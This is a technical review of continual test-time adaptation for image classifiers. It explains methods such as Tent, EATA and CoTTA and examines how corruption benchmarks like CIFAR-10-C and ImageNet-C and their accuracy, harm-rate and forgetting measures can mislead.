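# Benchmarks for continual test-time adaptation under sequential corruptions: what they measure and where they mislead

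## How a model adapts to unlabelled test images

In continual test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps updating its weights while in use, learning from the unlabelled images it has to classify. These images change over time, as when a car's camera records fog, then rain, then dusk. Researchers compare methods by running them on long sequences of artificially corrupted images and counting the errors. How to interpret these counts depends a good deal on how each method changes the weights between batches.

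### Source models and shifted inputs

Everything starts from a source model, a classifier that has finished its training on labelled images (the source data). Used unchanged, it works well as long as new images resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is the general name for a failure of that resemblance. The kind that matters most here is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, write it as two conditions on an image x and its label y, with s for source and t for test:

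pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), while pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x)

Under covariate shift, the images change but their correct labels don't, as when a dog is photographed in fog. Under concept shift, the correct labels themselves change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives the example of road-surface features that mean "safe" when dry and "unsafe" when wet. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a diagnostic model moves to a region where the disease is common. Most of the methods in the survey assume covariate shift and a fixed list of classes. This assumption matters a lot because a stream of unlabelled images holds no direct evidence that the correct labels have changed.

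Several neighbouring fields deal with shift too, and they differ in what the model may learn from and when.

| Setting | What the model learns from | When its weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source images together with unlabelled images from the new conditions | Before use; fixed afterwards |
| Ordinary continual learning | Labelled data for one task after another, often in several passes | During training on each task |
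| Test-time adaptation (TTA) | Unlabelled test images only | During use, typically under one condition |
| Continual test-time adaptation (CTTA) | Unlabelled test images only | During use, through changing conditions with no announced boundaries |

The source data are unavailable in the last two settings because whoever distributes a model may withhold them for privacy, bandwidth or profit. This rules out replaying old labelled examples to prevent forgetting, a standard remedy in continual learning. The lack of source data also changes what the model can forget. In ordinary continual learning, forgetting means doing worse on an earlier training task. For CTTA, Maharana and colleagues emphasize the loss of the source model's general competence, which its developers checked before releasing the model.

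### One update step

Suppose a batch of 64 images arrives. For each image the model computes a probability for every class, and its answer is the most probable one. A loss function then turns the batch of probabilities into a single number, backpropagation finds how that number depends on each adjustable weight, and the weights take a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

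Here θₜ is the model's weights when batch xₜ arrives, α is the learning rate (the size of the step) and L is the loss. The initial weights, θ₀, are those of the source model. In ordinary training L measures how far the predictions are from the labels, but the test images have no labels, so L has to be computed from the predictions themselves.

The model usually makes its predictions for a batch before updating on it, so what it learns from those images can improve its score only on later ones. When the corruption changes to fog, for example, the model processes the first foggy batch with weights still fitted to the earlier images.

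The most common unsupervised loss is entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, made it the sole objective for adaptation during use. For class probabilities pᵢ,

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The value is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability. Minimising it makes predictions more confident, whether or not they are correct.

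If a model assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.20 for fox, the entropy H is 1.03 using natural logarithms, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. The slope of the entropy with respect to the raw score behind each probability is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H), so one descent step of size 1 on those scores raises the score for dog by 0.17 and lowers cat by 0.05 and fox by 0.12. The new probabilities are 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.98. The step has reduced the loss but made the correct class less likely. Further steps push the probability of dog towards 1. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) proves that with one image per batch, the loss can only increase whichever probability was already largest.

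Real updates change the model's weights rather than the scores of one image, and all images in a batch share those weights. Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing to block the trivial solution, since a change that makes one prediction more confident must also work for the rest of the batch. They justified using entropy by observing that confident predictions are, on the whole, more often correct. That cannot fully explain why adaptation works, because in *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed every image that the source model had classified correctly from the adaptation data, and accuracy on separate images still rose by nearly as much as it did with the full data.

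Their own explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image just before it picks a class. Entropy minimisation pulls the embeddings of test images into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to the embeddings of training images from the same classes, and accuracy rises. After many more steps the clusters drift away, and accuracy falls. The clusters nearly always get tighter in both phases, so their tightness is not evidence that the model is still choosing the right classes.

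### Batch normalisation

A large part of the damage that corruption does to a network, and of the cheap repair, happens in one type of layer. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) as a way to speed up training. Convolutional networks process an image as a stack of channels, each responding to some visual pattern. A batch normalisation layer takes the activations x in one channel, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training:

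x′ = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. In normal use they stay fixed at averages over the training data, so each prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch.

Frozen statistics no longer match the activations under covariate shift. If a channel had mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2 in training, and fog changes these to 0.7 and 0.1, normalising with the stored values gives outputs with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 (before scale and shift), instead of 0 and 1. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) plotted activations from corrupted images and found them outside the range that later layers received in training. Recomputing μ and σ on each test batch brought them back into that range.

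This is BN adaptation, the simplest method in the field. It has no loss and no gradient, and it leaves every learned weight alone. In the per-batch form nothing passes from one batch to the next, so mistakes have no way to build up. Small batches give noisy estimates, however, and for that case Schneider and colleagues blend the two sources of information:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

with the same formula for the variance. Here n is the number of test images and N sets how much the training statistics count, as if they came from N extra images. With N = 16 and n = 64, the test batch supplies 80 per cent of the estimate.

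Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics on test images corrects only the mean and variance of each channel. It also assumes that each batch is a fair sample of the current condition. If neighbouring images in a foggy stream all show the same kind of object, the batch mean reflects that object as well as the fog, and subtracting it removes information the classifier needs. The method does not apply to the many vision transformers that use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image.

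### Tent, ETA and EATA

Like BN adaptation, Tent replaces the stored statistics with those of the current batch, but it also updates γ and β in every normalisation layer by gradient descent on the entropy of the predictions. These parameters make up less than 1 per cent of the model. Wang and colleagues updated only these because the weights are the only remaining information about the source data, and changing all of them could make the model diverge from what it learned in training. Unlike the batch statistics, γ and β carry over between batches, so each update starts from where the previous one ended.

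Tent computes a gradient from every image. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, because gradients from very uncertain predictions are unreliable. Their method, ETA, applies two filters. The first drops any image whose prediction entropy H exceeds a threshold H₀, set at 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, and weights the remaining images by exp(H₀ − H), so that more confident predictions count for more. The second skips an image as redundant if its output probabilities have high cosine similarity to a moving average of the model's recent outputs. Skipping these images saves computation, and it should also keep a class that already dominates the predictions from supplying most of the gradient.

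Entropy filters such as the first one remove uncertain predictions but let confident mistakes through, as the cat picture shows. For three classes the threshold is 0.44, so the prediction of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.03, contributes nothing. If the model had instead given dog 0.90, cat 0.07 and fox 0.03, the entropy would be 0.39. The image would then pass the filter with a weight slightly above 1 and push the model further in the wrong direction.

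EATA is ETA plus a penalty on moving weights that mattered to the source model. The penalty is

β Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the source value of an adjustable weight, ωᵢ its importance, and β (not the shift parameter above) the strength of the penalty. The importance comes from Fisher information: Niu and colleagues run the source model on a small set of images that resemble the source data, treat its own answers as labels, and average the squared gradient of the loss for each weight. A weight with large gradients is one whose movement would quickly alter those answers. The calculation happens once, before adaptation, on 2,000 images in their main experiments, though they report that a few hundred suffice. The images need no labels. Someone still has to obtain them, and a strict reading of TTA, under which the model has only the test stream, would not allow it.

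Filters can also be too strict. If almost no images pass, γ and β barely change, and the method does little more than BN adaptation. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) describes this state as effectively inactive.

### CoTTA and its teacher

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoTTA, a method designed for conditions that keep changing. CoTTA uses pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces and then trains on as though they were true. A pseudo-label can be hard, naming one class, or soft, giving a probability for every class. Tent can also be described as using pseudo-labels, because the entropy it minimizes equals the usual training loss when a prediction serves as its own soft label. The weakness of pseudo-labels is that they come from the model being trained, so they may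 be wrong.

CoTTA separates the two roles by keeping two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent. The teacher provides the pseudo-labels, and its weights θ′ follow the student's as a moving average:

θ′ₜ₊₁ = α θ′ₜ + (1 − α) θₜ₊₁

In this formula, α is a smoothing factor, not the learning rate. At α = 0.999, the teacher moves only a thousandth of the way towards the student after a bad student update. The student minimises −Σᵢ y′ᵢ log ŷᵢ, where y′ is the teacher's output and ŷ is the student's. The teacher also makes the final prediction for each image. *AR-TTA* (2023), a later method, uses the same arrangement because averaged weights give less noisy pseudo-labels and respond more slowly to bad feedback. The teacher is also slow to pick up good corrections, which is a disadvantage when conditions change quickly.

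CoTTA refines the pseudo-label further only when the unadapted source model has low confidence in the image, a rough sign of a large shift. It makes altered copies of the image (32 in the experiments on small images, with changes in colour, position, blur and noise) and averages the teacher's predictions over them. Wang and colleagues found that augmenting easy images could worsen the results.

The last component, random restoration, resets each of the student's weights to its source value with a small probability p after each update. At the paper's setting of p = 0.01, a given weight has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of not being restored in 100 batches, so roughly two thirds of the weights are restored at least once in that time. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives the share as 0.1 per cent per step, and at that rate the same turnover would take about 1,000 batches.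 Published results for "CoTTA" may therefore not all use equally strong restoration. Because restoration limits drift, CoTTA updates all the trainable weights and not just those in the normalisation layers. It needs more memory to store a second network and more computation to make extra predictions for each uncertain image.

### Error accumulation and the defences against it

In all the gradient-based methods, wrong predictions shape the update, and the updated model then makes some new mistakes because of it. This feedback loop is called error accumulation. After a period of severe corruption, the model may stay damaged even when the images become easy again.

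Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace the loop to a skew that exists before any adaptation. A shift moves the embeddings of some images across the boundary into a neighbouring class. The boundary does not move, because updating the normalisation parameters leaves the final classifier unchanged. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group instead of separating it, and the favoured class absorbs more images at each step. In an experiment with heavy artificial fog, the source model labelled 25.5 per cent of the images "geyser", although only 0.2 per cent showed geysers. After entropy minimisation, the share labelled "geyser" rose to 99.3 per cent. The network used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, so it lacked the correction that batch statistics would have provided.

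One defence is to have the model learn only from selected images, as ETA does. Nielen and colleagues reweight images instead of excluding them, dividing each image's loss by the share of recent predictions that went to the same class. With 1,000 classes, if "geyser" made up 25.5 per cent of recent predictions, an image classified as a geyser would count about 250 times less than one from a class with its even share of 0.1 per cent. This assumes that classes appear about equally often, so the method would down-weight a real run of geysers just as it would a run of mistaken geyser predictions.

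Anchoring instead limits how far the weights move from the source model. EATA's penalty discourages changes to important weights, and CoTTA's restoration repeatedly resets a few random weights to their source values. Neither requires identifying which predictions were wrong. However, the source model may be poor under the current condition, so an anchor strong enough to prevent all drift would also prevent most of the adaptation.

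Resetting is the most drastic measure. It returns all the adjustable weights to their source values, which erases accumulated errors along with everything useful the model has learned. The difficulty is deciding when to do it. Some experiments reset Tent at each change of condition, but a deployed system seldom knows when conditions change. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe SAR, another entropy-based method, as having a recovery step that responds to a collapse in the batch loss. The simplest option is a fixed schedule, which Press and colleagues used as a baseline in *RDumb*. It needs no signal from the stream, only an interval chosen in advance.

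## The standard stream of corrupted images

Comparing these defences requires a common sequence of images. Most papers take theirs from one of three datasets of artificially corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and show the model one kind of corruption after another. These datasets predate CTTA and were designed to test how well a fixed network handles corrupted images, which explains some oddities of the CTTA test.

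### Building the corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced 15 functions for corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The functions fall into four families, each with one additional spare function.

| Family | Corruptions, in the order of the standard stream | Spare corruption |
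|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelate, JPEG | Saturate |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. This is covariate shift by construction because the labels stay the same. Where possible, the corruption functions also vary randomly within a severity, and every foggy image has its own fog cloud. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the conditions are not perfectly separate. An image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight JPEG damage.

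CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, tiny pictures in ten classes. The 2019 paper does not list CIFAR-100-C among its released versions, but later papers credit it to the same authors and use it the same way, with 10,000 images in 100 classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for development, because a researcher who tunes a model on the 15 test corruptions will overestimate its robustness.

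Their score for a network f on corruption c adds up its error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The division prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. CTTA researchers kept the images but dropped the division and the four milder severities.

### The CoTTA protocol

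Earlier work on test-time adaptation usually started afresh from the source model for each corruption. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues joined the corruptions into one stream. On CIFAR-10-C the test runs as follows:

1. Load a source model trained on clean images, here a WideResNet-28 that anyone can download.
2. Present the 10,000 images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, in batches of 200 with the classes mixed.
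3. Record the model's predictions for each batch, let the method take one gradient step, and move on. No batch comes back.
4. Go straight on to shot noise, then impulse noise, and so on through to JPEG. The method gets no signal that the corruption has changed, and the test never restores the source weights (though a method may do so itself).
5. Compute the error rate for each corruption and average the 15 values.

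Since every corruption has the same number of images, this average is also the share of all 150,000 images that the model misclassified as they arrived. CIFAR-100-C works the same way but uses a ResNeXt-29, and ImageNet-C usually uses a ResNet-50.

Using only severity 5 makes adaptation look more valuable than it would in milder conditions. In *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) also tested a stream in which each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and falls back again. BN adaptation cut the CIFAR-10-C error from 24.7 to 13.7 per cent over that whole stream, a gain of 11.0 points, and from 43.5 to 20.4 per cent at severity 5 alone, a gain of 23.1 points. The difference comes from the severities rather than the gradual pace, because neither the source model nor BN adaptation carries anything from one batch to the next.

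### One name, several streams

"ImageNet-C, continual setting" can refer to tests of quite different lengths. Maharana and colleagues give 5,000 images per corruption when they describe the protocol and 50,000 when they describe the dataset. Researchers use both the full dataset and a shorter stream that takes a tenth of its images. With one update per batch, the number of updates is the number of images divided by the batch size.

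| Stream | Images in total | Updates at batch size 64 | Updates at batch size 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 5,000 per corruption | 75,000 | about 1,172 | 375 |
| CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C | 150,000 | about 2,344 | 750 |
| ImageNet-C, 50,000 per corruption | 750,000 | about 11,719 | 3,750 |

A method may thus make 375 updates or more than 11,000 on streams with the same name. In the usual CIFAR set-up it makes only 50 updates per corruption, which is few for a system that is supposed to adapt indefinitely. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) looped the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, CoTTA eventually did worse with a teacher that changed slowly than with one that never changed. Press and colleagues found that even the 750,000-image version, known as Concatenated ImageNet-C or CIN-C, can fail to reveal a collapse.

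Papers also differ in how many orders of the corruptions they test. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues averaged over ten orders, while Döbler and colleagues reported results for the single order in the table of corruptions above. The order cannot affect the error of the source model or BN adaptation, so these two baselines help check whether two such streams are otherwise alike. The source errors are nearly the same, at 82.4 and 82.0 per cent, but the BN adaptation errors differ more, at 72.1 per cent over ten orders and 68.6 per cent in the single order.

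So something other than the order must differ, plausibly the batch size. When Döbler and colleagues computed the batch statistics from a sliding window of recent images, the ImageNet-C error was 74.6 per cent with a window of 8, 71.0 with 16 and 69.3 with 32. Whatever the cause, the 3.5-point discrepancy is as large as CoTTA's lead over Tent in the ten-order results.

Different source models cause larger discrepancies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, report 44.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C for an unadapted ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, report 38.8 per cent for an unadapted network of the same name. Their unadapted ResNet-50 scores 31.5 per cent, against 18.0 per cent for the one that Döbler and colleagues used. None of these models had been adapted, so the differences must come from the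 networks or the images.

Differences between source models can change whether a method appears to help. Tent raised accuracy from 18.0 to 37.4 per cent on the weaker ResNet-50, but on the stronger one it ended at 31.2 per cent, marginally below the source model. A new method's error rate therefore means little without the source model's error rate from the same code and weights.

### The same photographs fifteen times

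The CIFAR-10-C stream contains 150,000 images but only 10,000 distinct photographs, because every corruption is applied to the same test set. When the model classifies a pixelated truck, it has already processed the same photograph under 13 other corruptions.

Repeating the same images under each corruption gives a learning method an opportunity that few deployed systems would have. When the truck first appears, under Gaussian noise, the method trains on its own prediction. If the updated weights retain something about that picture, the truck is easier to classify the next time, and the error rate falls for a reason unrelated to handling corruption. The repetition can also do harm, because training on a wrong prediction can reinforce it under each new corruption. Repetition neither helps nor hurts the source model and BN adaptation, so comparing them with a method that learns across batches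 is not quite fair.

It is uncertain how much familiarity contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran their method through the ImageNet-C sequence ten times, and accuracy was 61.9 per cent in the first round and 62.5 to 62.6 per cent afterwards. Seeing every image again therefore added less than one point. But their method leaves the network's weights unchanged and corrects predictions using a few running statistics for each class, which can hold little information about an individual photograph. CoTTA trains the whole network, so it has much more capacity to memorise.

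Running a method on two streams of equal length would directly separate adapting to the corruption from recognising repeated photographs. One stream would give each of the 15 corruptions its own 3,333 photographs, and the other would reuse a single set of 3,333 for every corruption. Both would be easy to build from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The CIFAR test sets are less suitable because they would provide only 666 photographs per corruption.

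### Published results

The table below gives mean error rates as percentages. The first column combines the results of Wang and colleagues with the RMT results of Döbler and colleagues, who used the same network. The single-order ImageNet-C column comes from Döbler and colleagues, and the ten-order column comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, one order | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, ten orders |
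|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| BN adaptation | 20.4 | 68.6 | 72.1 |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7 | 62.6 | 66.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 62.7 | 63.0 |
| RMT, no source images during use | 14.5 | 59.8 | – |
| RMT, replaying source images | 13.9 | 57.9 | – |

RMT (robust mean teacher) is a student-teacher method like CoTTA. Its loss is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels, and it pulls the features of each test image towards the average features of the nearest source class. Its stronger version also keeps training on labelled source images during the test, which the usual definition of CTTA forbids. The other version uses none during the test but still needs source images for a warm-up beforehand.

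Maharana and colleagues compiled a much longer list from earlier publications. Their CIFAR-10-C errors for the source model (43.5 per cent), BN adaptation (20.4), Tent (20.7), CoTTA (16.2) and RMT (13.9) match the original papers, although the RMT figure is the one with source replay. The lowest error in their list, 12.6 per cent for Continual-MAE, comes from a vision transformer. The list has no unadapted transformer to compare it with, only the WideResNet at 43.5 per cent, so readers cannot tell how much of the low error is due to adaptation.

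Their other tables agree less well with the originals. On ImageNet-C they report an error of 56.2 per cent for CoTTA, against 62.7 and 63.0 in the two earlier papers. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C they report 34.2 per cent, where Wang and colleagues measured 60.9. The source error is about 46 per cent, so Tent is clearly better than the source model by the first figure and much worse by the second. A difference in set-up may explain this, but the compiled numbers are not a safe basis for ranking methods.

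BN adaptation alone accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA reduces the source model's error by 27.3 points, and BN adaptation achieves 23.1 of those points, or 85 per cent. For RMT with replay, the share is 78 per cent. On ImageNet-C, BN adaptation accounts for less of CoTTA's gain, 69 per cent in the single order and 53 per cent over ten orders. BN adaptation is therefore a much better baseline than the source model for judging whether updating weights is worthwhile on these networks. Against that baseline, CoTTA gains 4.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, about a fifth of the remaining errors.

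Wang and colleagues also added CoTTA's parts one at a time. The error was 18.3 per cent with the averaged teacher alone, fell to 17.4 when they added averaging over altered copies of the image, and fell to 16.2 when they added random restoration. The noise and blur in the altered copies resemble some of the test corruptions, so part of the improvement from averaging over them may not carry over to other corruptions.

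Tent does no better than BN adaptation on the CIFAR-10-C average, and its advantage is mostly confined to the start of the stream. It has lower error on all three initial noise corruptions, by 7.7 points on impulse noise, but after that only on glass blur and JPEG. On brightness, the mildest of the 15 corruptions, Tent has already adapted to ten others and its error is 12.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 for BN adaptation and 9.3 for the source model. When Wang and colleagues reset Tent at every change of corruption, its brightness error was 7.9 per cent and its average error 18.6. This suggests that the high brightness error comes from damage accumulated during earlier adaptation, not from brightness itself.

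### Driving scenes: Cityscapes to ACDC

Wang and colleagues set up a second kind of stream for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as road or car to every pixel. They took a SegFormer-B5 model trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in clear weather, and tested it on ACDC, which contains real driving photographs taken in adverse conditions. The stream has 400 images in fog, then 400 at night, 400 in rain and 400 in snow, and this cycle runs ten times. With one image per batch, that makes 16,000 updates, over 20 times as many as in the usual CIFAR stream.

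The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), for which higher is better. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to that class by the number that at least one of them does, then averages the results across classes. Over the ten rounds, the source model scored 56.7 per cent, BN adaptation 52.0, Tent 52.3 and CoTTA 58.6. BN adaptation is very effective on CIFAR-10-C but lowers the score here. SegFormer has only one batch normalisation layer, so the method has almost nothing useful to correct.

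In the first round, Tent averaged 56.7 per cent over the four conditions, the same as the source model, so it would have looked harmless in a shorter test. By the tenth round, its score at night had dropped from 40.2 to 29.8 per cent. CoTTA's scores barely changed, going from 70.9 per cent in fog in the first round to 70.8 in the last.

The cycle is meant to imitate a car that meets the same kinds of weather again, and to measure forgetting. But the second round of fog uses the same 400 photographs as the first, so CoTTA's steady score shows that its performance is stable on these photographs, not necessarily on new fog. The score also shows that seeing the photographs nine more times did not help, at least with this network and a learning rate chosen for single images.

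### Taking a score at its word

CoTTA's 16.2 per cent error on CIFAR-10-C means that one WideResNet-28, updated after every batch, misclassified about 24,300 of 150,000 images as they arrived. The figure is about 30,600 with BN adaptation and about 65,000 with no adaptation. Five runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so seed variation does not explain the advantage over BN adaptation. However, the test covers only 10,000 photographs with evenly mixed classes, under 15 severe corruptions in one order, over a few hundred updates. Maharana and colleagues likewise advise reading such numbers as performance under controlled covariate shift, not as a general ability to adapt.

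The average also depends on how often each corruption occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequencies, whereas the standard stream weights all 15 equally. Suppose a camera meets the brightness corruption 95 per cent of the time and Gaussian noise the other 5 per cent, and the published error rates for these two still hold. The source model would then have an error rate of 12.45 per cent and Tent 12.83 per cent. Tent would therefore do slightly worse than the source model for this camera, even though it makes fewer than half as many errors on the standard stream.

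## Measures of accuracy and forgetting

Researchers can summarise a run by averaging results over the 15 corruptions with equal weight. From the same predictions, they can also compute accuracy at each point in the stream, accuracy on the worst corruption, or the share of corruptions on which adaptation lowered accuracy. Forgetting takes extra work to measure because it concerns images the model has already processed.

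### Scores from a single pass

Suppose a stream has n images and K conditions. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly when it arrives, and 0 otherwise. Let aₖ be the average of cᵢ over the images of condition k, and let sₖ be the source model's accuracy on the same images.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Online accuracy | (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ |
| Mean error over conditions | 1 − (1/K) Σₖ aₖ |
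| Accuracy over time, at image t | Average of cᵢ over the w images up to t |
| Final accuracy | The same average at the end of the stream |
| Worst-condition accuracy | minₖ aₖ |
| Harm rate | Number of conditions with aₖ < sₖ, divided by K |

Online accuracy and mean error generally do not add up to 1 when conditions contain different numbers of images. With 9,000 foggy images and 1,000 noisy ones, the mean error gives each noisy image nine times the weight of a foggy one.

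Accuracy over time depends on the window size w. With w = 200 and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error from sampling is 2.8 points, so a small dip in a single batch is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen.

A method can outperform the source model on average and still fall below it by the end of the stream. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, a 2024 paper that extends EATA, reports that EATA averaged 57.0 per cent mIoU over the ten rounds of the Cityscapes-to-ACDC driving stream, slightly above the source model's 56.7. In the tenth round, however, EATA's average over the four conditions was 56.2, below the source model.

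"Final accuracy" can also mean the model's average accuracy when it is tested on every condition after the stream ends. *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Qiao and Peng, 2024) uses this measure, which avoids the simpler version's heavy dependence on which condition comes last.

### Harm on individual conditions

An invented example shows how the mean and the harm rate can disagree. The entries are accuracies in per cent.

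| | A | B | C | Mean | Worst condition | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40.0 | 20 | – |
| Adapter X | 45 | 50 | 50 | 48.3 | 45 | 1 in 3 |
| Adapter Y | 35 | 48 | 61 | 48.0 | 35 | 0 |

X has higher mean accuracy and higher worst-condition accuracy than Y. But on condition C, X is ten points less accurate than the unadapted source model, while Y is at least as accurate as the source model on every condition. If A and B are equally common, Y has higher overall accuracy than X once C makes up more than about 35 per cent of the images.

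In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, CoTTA raised a vision transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 39.8 to 50.5 per cent without resets. But it was less accurate than the unadapted source model on four of the 15 corruptions (fog, brightness, contrast and JPEG), a harm rate of 27 per cent. On brightness, it lowered accuracy from 73.3 to 57.7 per cent.

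Worst-condition accuracy makes the same run look much better. The source model's lowest accuracy was 11.7 per cent, on impulse noise, and CoTTA's was 36.5 per cent, on contrast. The minimum more than tripled, even though CoTTA scored 9 percentage points lower on contrast than the source model, which reached 45.5 per cent.

The harm rate ignores the size of a loss. In the CIFAR-10-C results that Maharana and colleagues compiled, EATA's error on brightness is 9.4 per cent and the source model's is 9.3. That difference of about ten images counts as one harmed condition, as does CoTTA's loss of 15.6 points. The average shortfall, (1/K) Σₖ max(0, sₖ − aₖ), distinguishes the two cases, at 2.0 points for CoTTA on the transformer and less than 0.01 for EATA.

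### The 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C

Guha Majumdar and Saha computed harm rates for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images per condition and batches of 200. They compared BN adaptation, Tent and their own reimplementation of EATA. Every method started each condition from a fresh copy of the source model, so damage could not carry over from one condition to the next, and the results measure ordinary TTA rather than continual TTA.

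| Method | Mean gain over source, in points | 95% confidence interval | Conditions harmed | Accuracy on impulse noise, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | 12.17 | 9.40 to 15.10 | 7 of 75 | 63.7% |
| Tent | 13.29 | 10.28 to 16.29 | 6 of 75 | 67.0% |
| EATA, reimplemented | 12.25 | 9.41 to 15.21 | 7 of 75 | 64.0% |

The source model was least accurate on impulse noise at severity 5, at 27.1 per cent, and all three methods more than doubled its accuracy there. But all three lowered accuracy on brightness at severities 1 to 3, and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. BN adaptation and EATA also lowered it on fog at severity 2. The source model was already at least 90 per cent accurate on these images, so adaptation had little to correct. The losses were small. On brightness at severity 1, Tent lost 1.14 points, EATA 0.89 and BN adaptation 0.79.

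The harm rate depends on which severities a benchmark includes. At severity 1, each method did worse than the source model on four of the 15 corruptions, or 27 per cent. At severities 4 and 5, no method did worse on any corruption. A test with resets that used only severity 5 would give a harm rate of zero, even though Tent falls below the source model on brightness in the continual stream.

Guha Majumdar and Saha decline to rank the three methods because the methods' confidence intervals overlap, but this overlap is weak evidence of a tie. The intervals are wide mainly because all three methods gain much more on noise (more than 25 points) than on weather (about 5). Tent's average is higher than BN adaptation's at every severity, by 0.5 points at severity 1 and 1.9 at severity 5. Its mean lead over EATA is 1.04 points, and the mean absolute difference between them is 1.08, so EATA can rarely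 have beaten Tent by much. A confidence interval for the difference between two methods on the same conditions would be a better test, though it would still cover only one source model and one dataset.

EATA's accuracy differed from BN adaptation's by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's reliability filter letting few images contribute, but the redundancy filter is the more likely cause. They set its similarity threshold to 0.05 and the weight of the anti-forgetting penalty to 2,000, the values Niu and colleagues used for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues used 0.4 and 1.

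The threshold's effect depends on the number of classes. If recent predictions are spread evenly over C classes, their average has a cosine similarity of at least 1/√C with any new prediction. For 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so an image can fall below a threshold of 0.05. For ten classes it is 0.32, so the filter would reject practically every image after the first batch. With their own settings, Niu and colleagues reported that EATA learned from about 82 per cent of the CIFAR-10-C images and had a slightly lower error than Tent, 19.7 against 20.2 per cent. EATA probably nearly matched BN adaptation because of the threshold, not because of its design.

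### Accuracy on clean images

In CTTA, forgetting usually means that a model has become worse at classifying clean images of the kind it originally learned from. If A(θ) is the accuracy of a model with weights θ on such images, the loss after t updates is

F = A(θ₀) − A(θₜ)

Niu and colleagues measured forgetting with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After adapting the model to a corruption at severity 5, they tested it on the original validation images. They did this both with the model reset before each new corruption and with no resets.

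Without resets, Tent's accuracy on clean and corrupted images fell rapidly after the first three corruptions and eventually reached 0 per cent. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed very close to its original level throughout. Resetting Tent before each corruption reduced its loss of accuracy on clean images but did not eliminate it, and the loss was greater for more severe corruptions.

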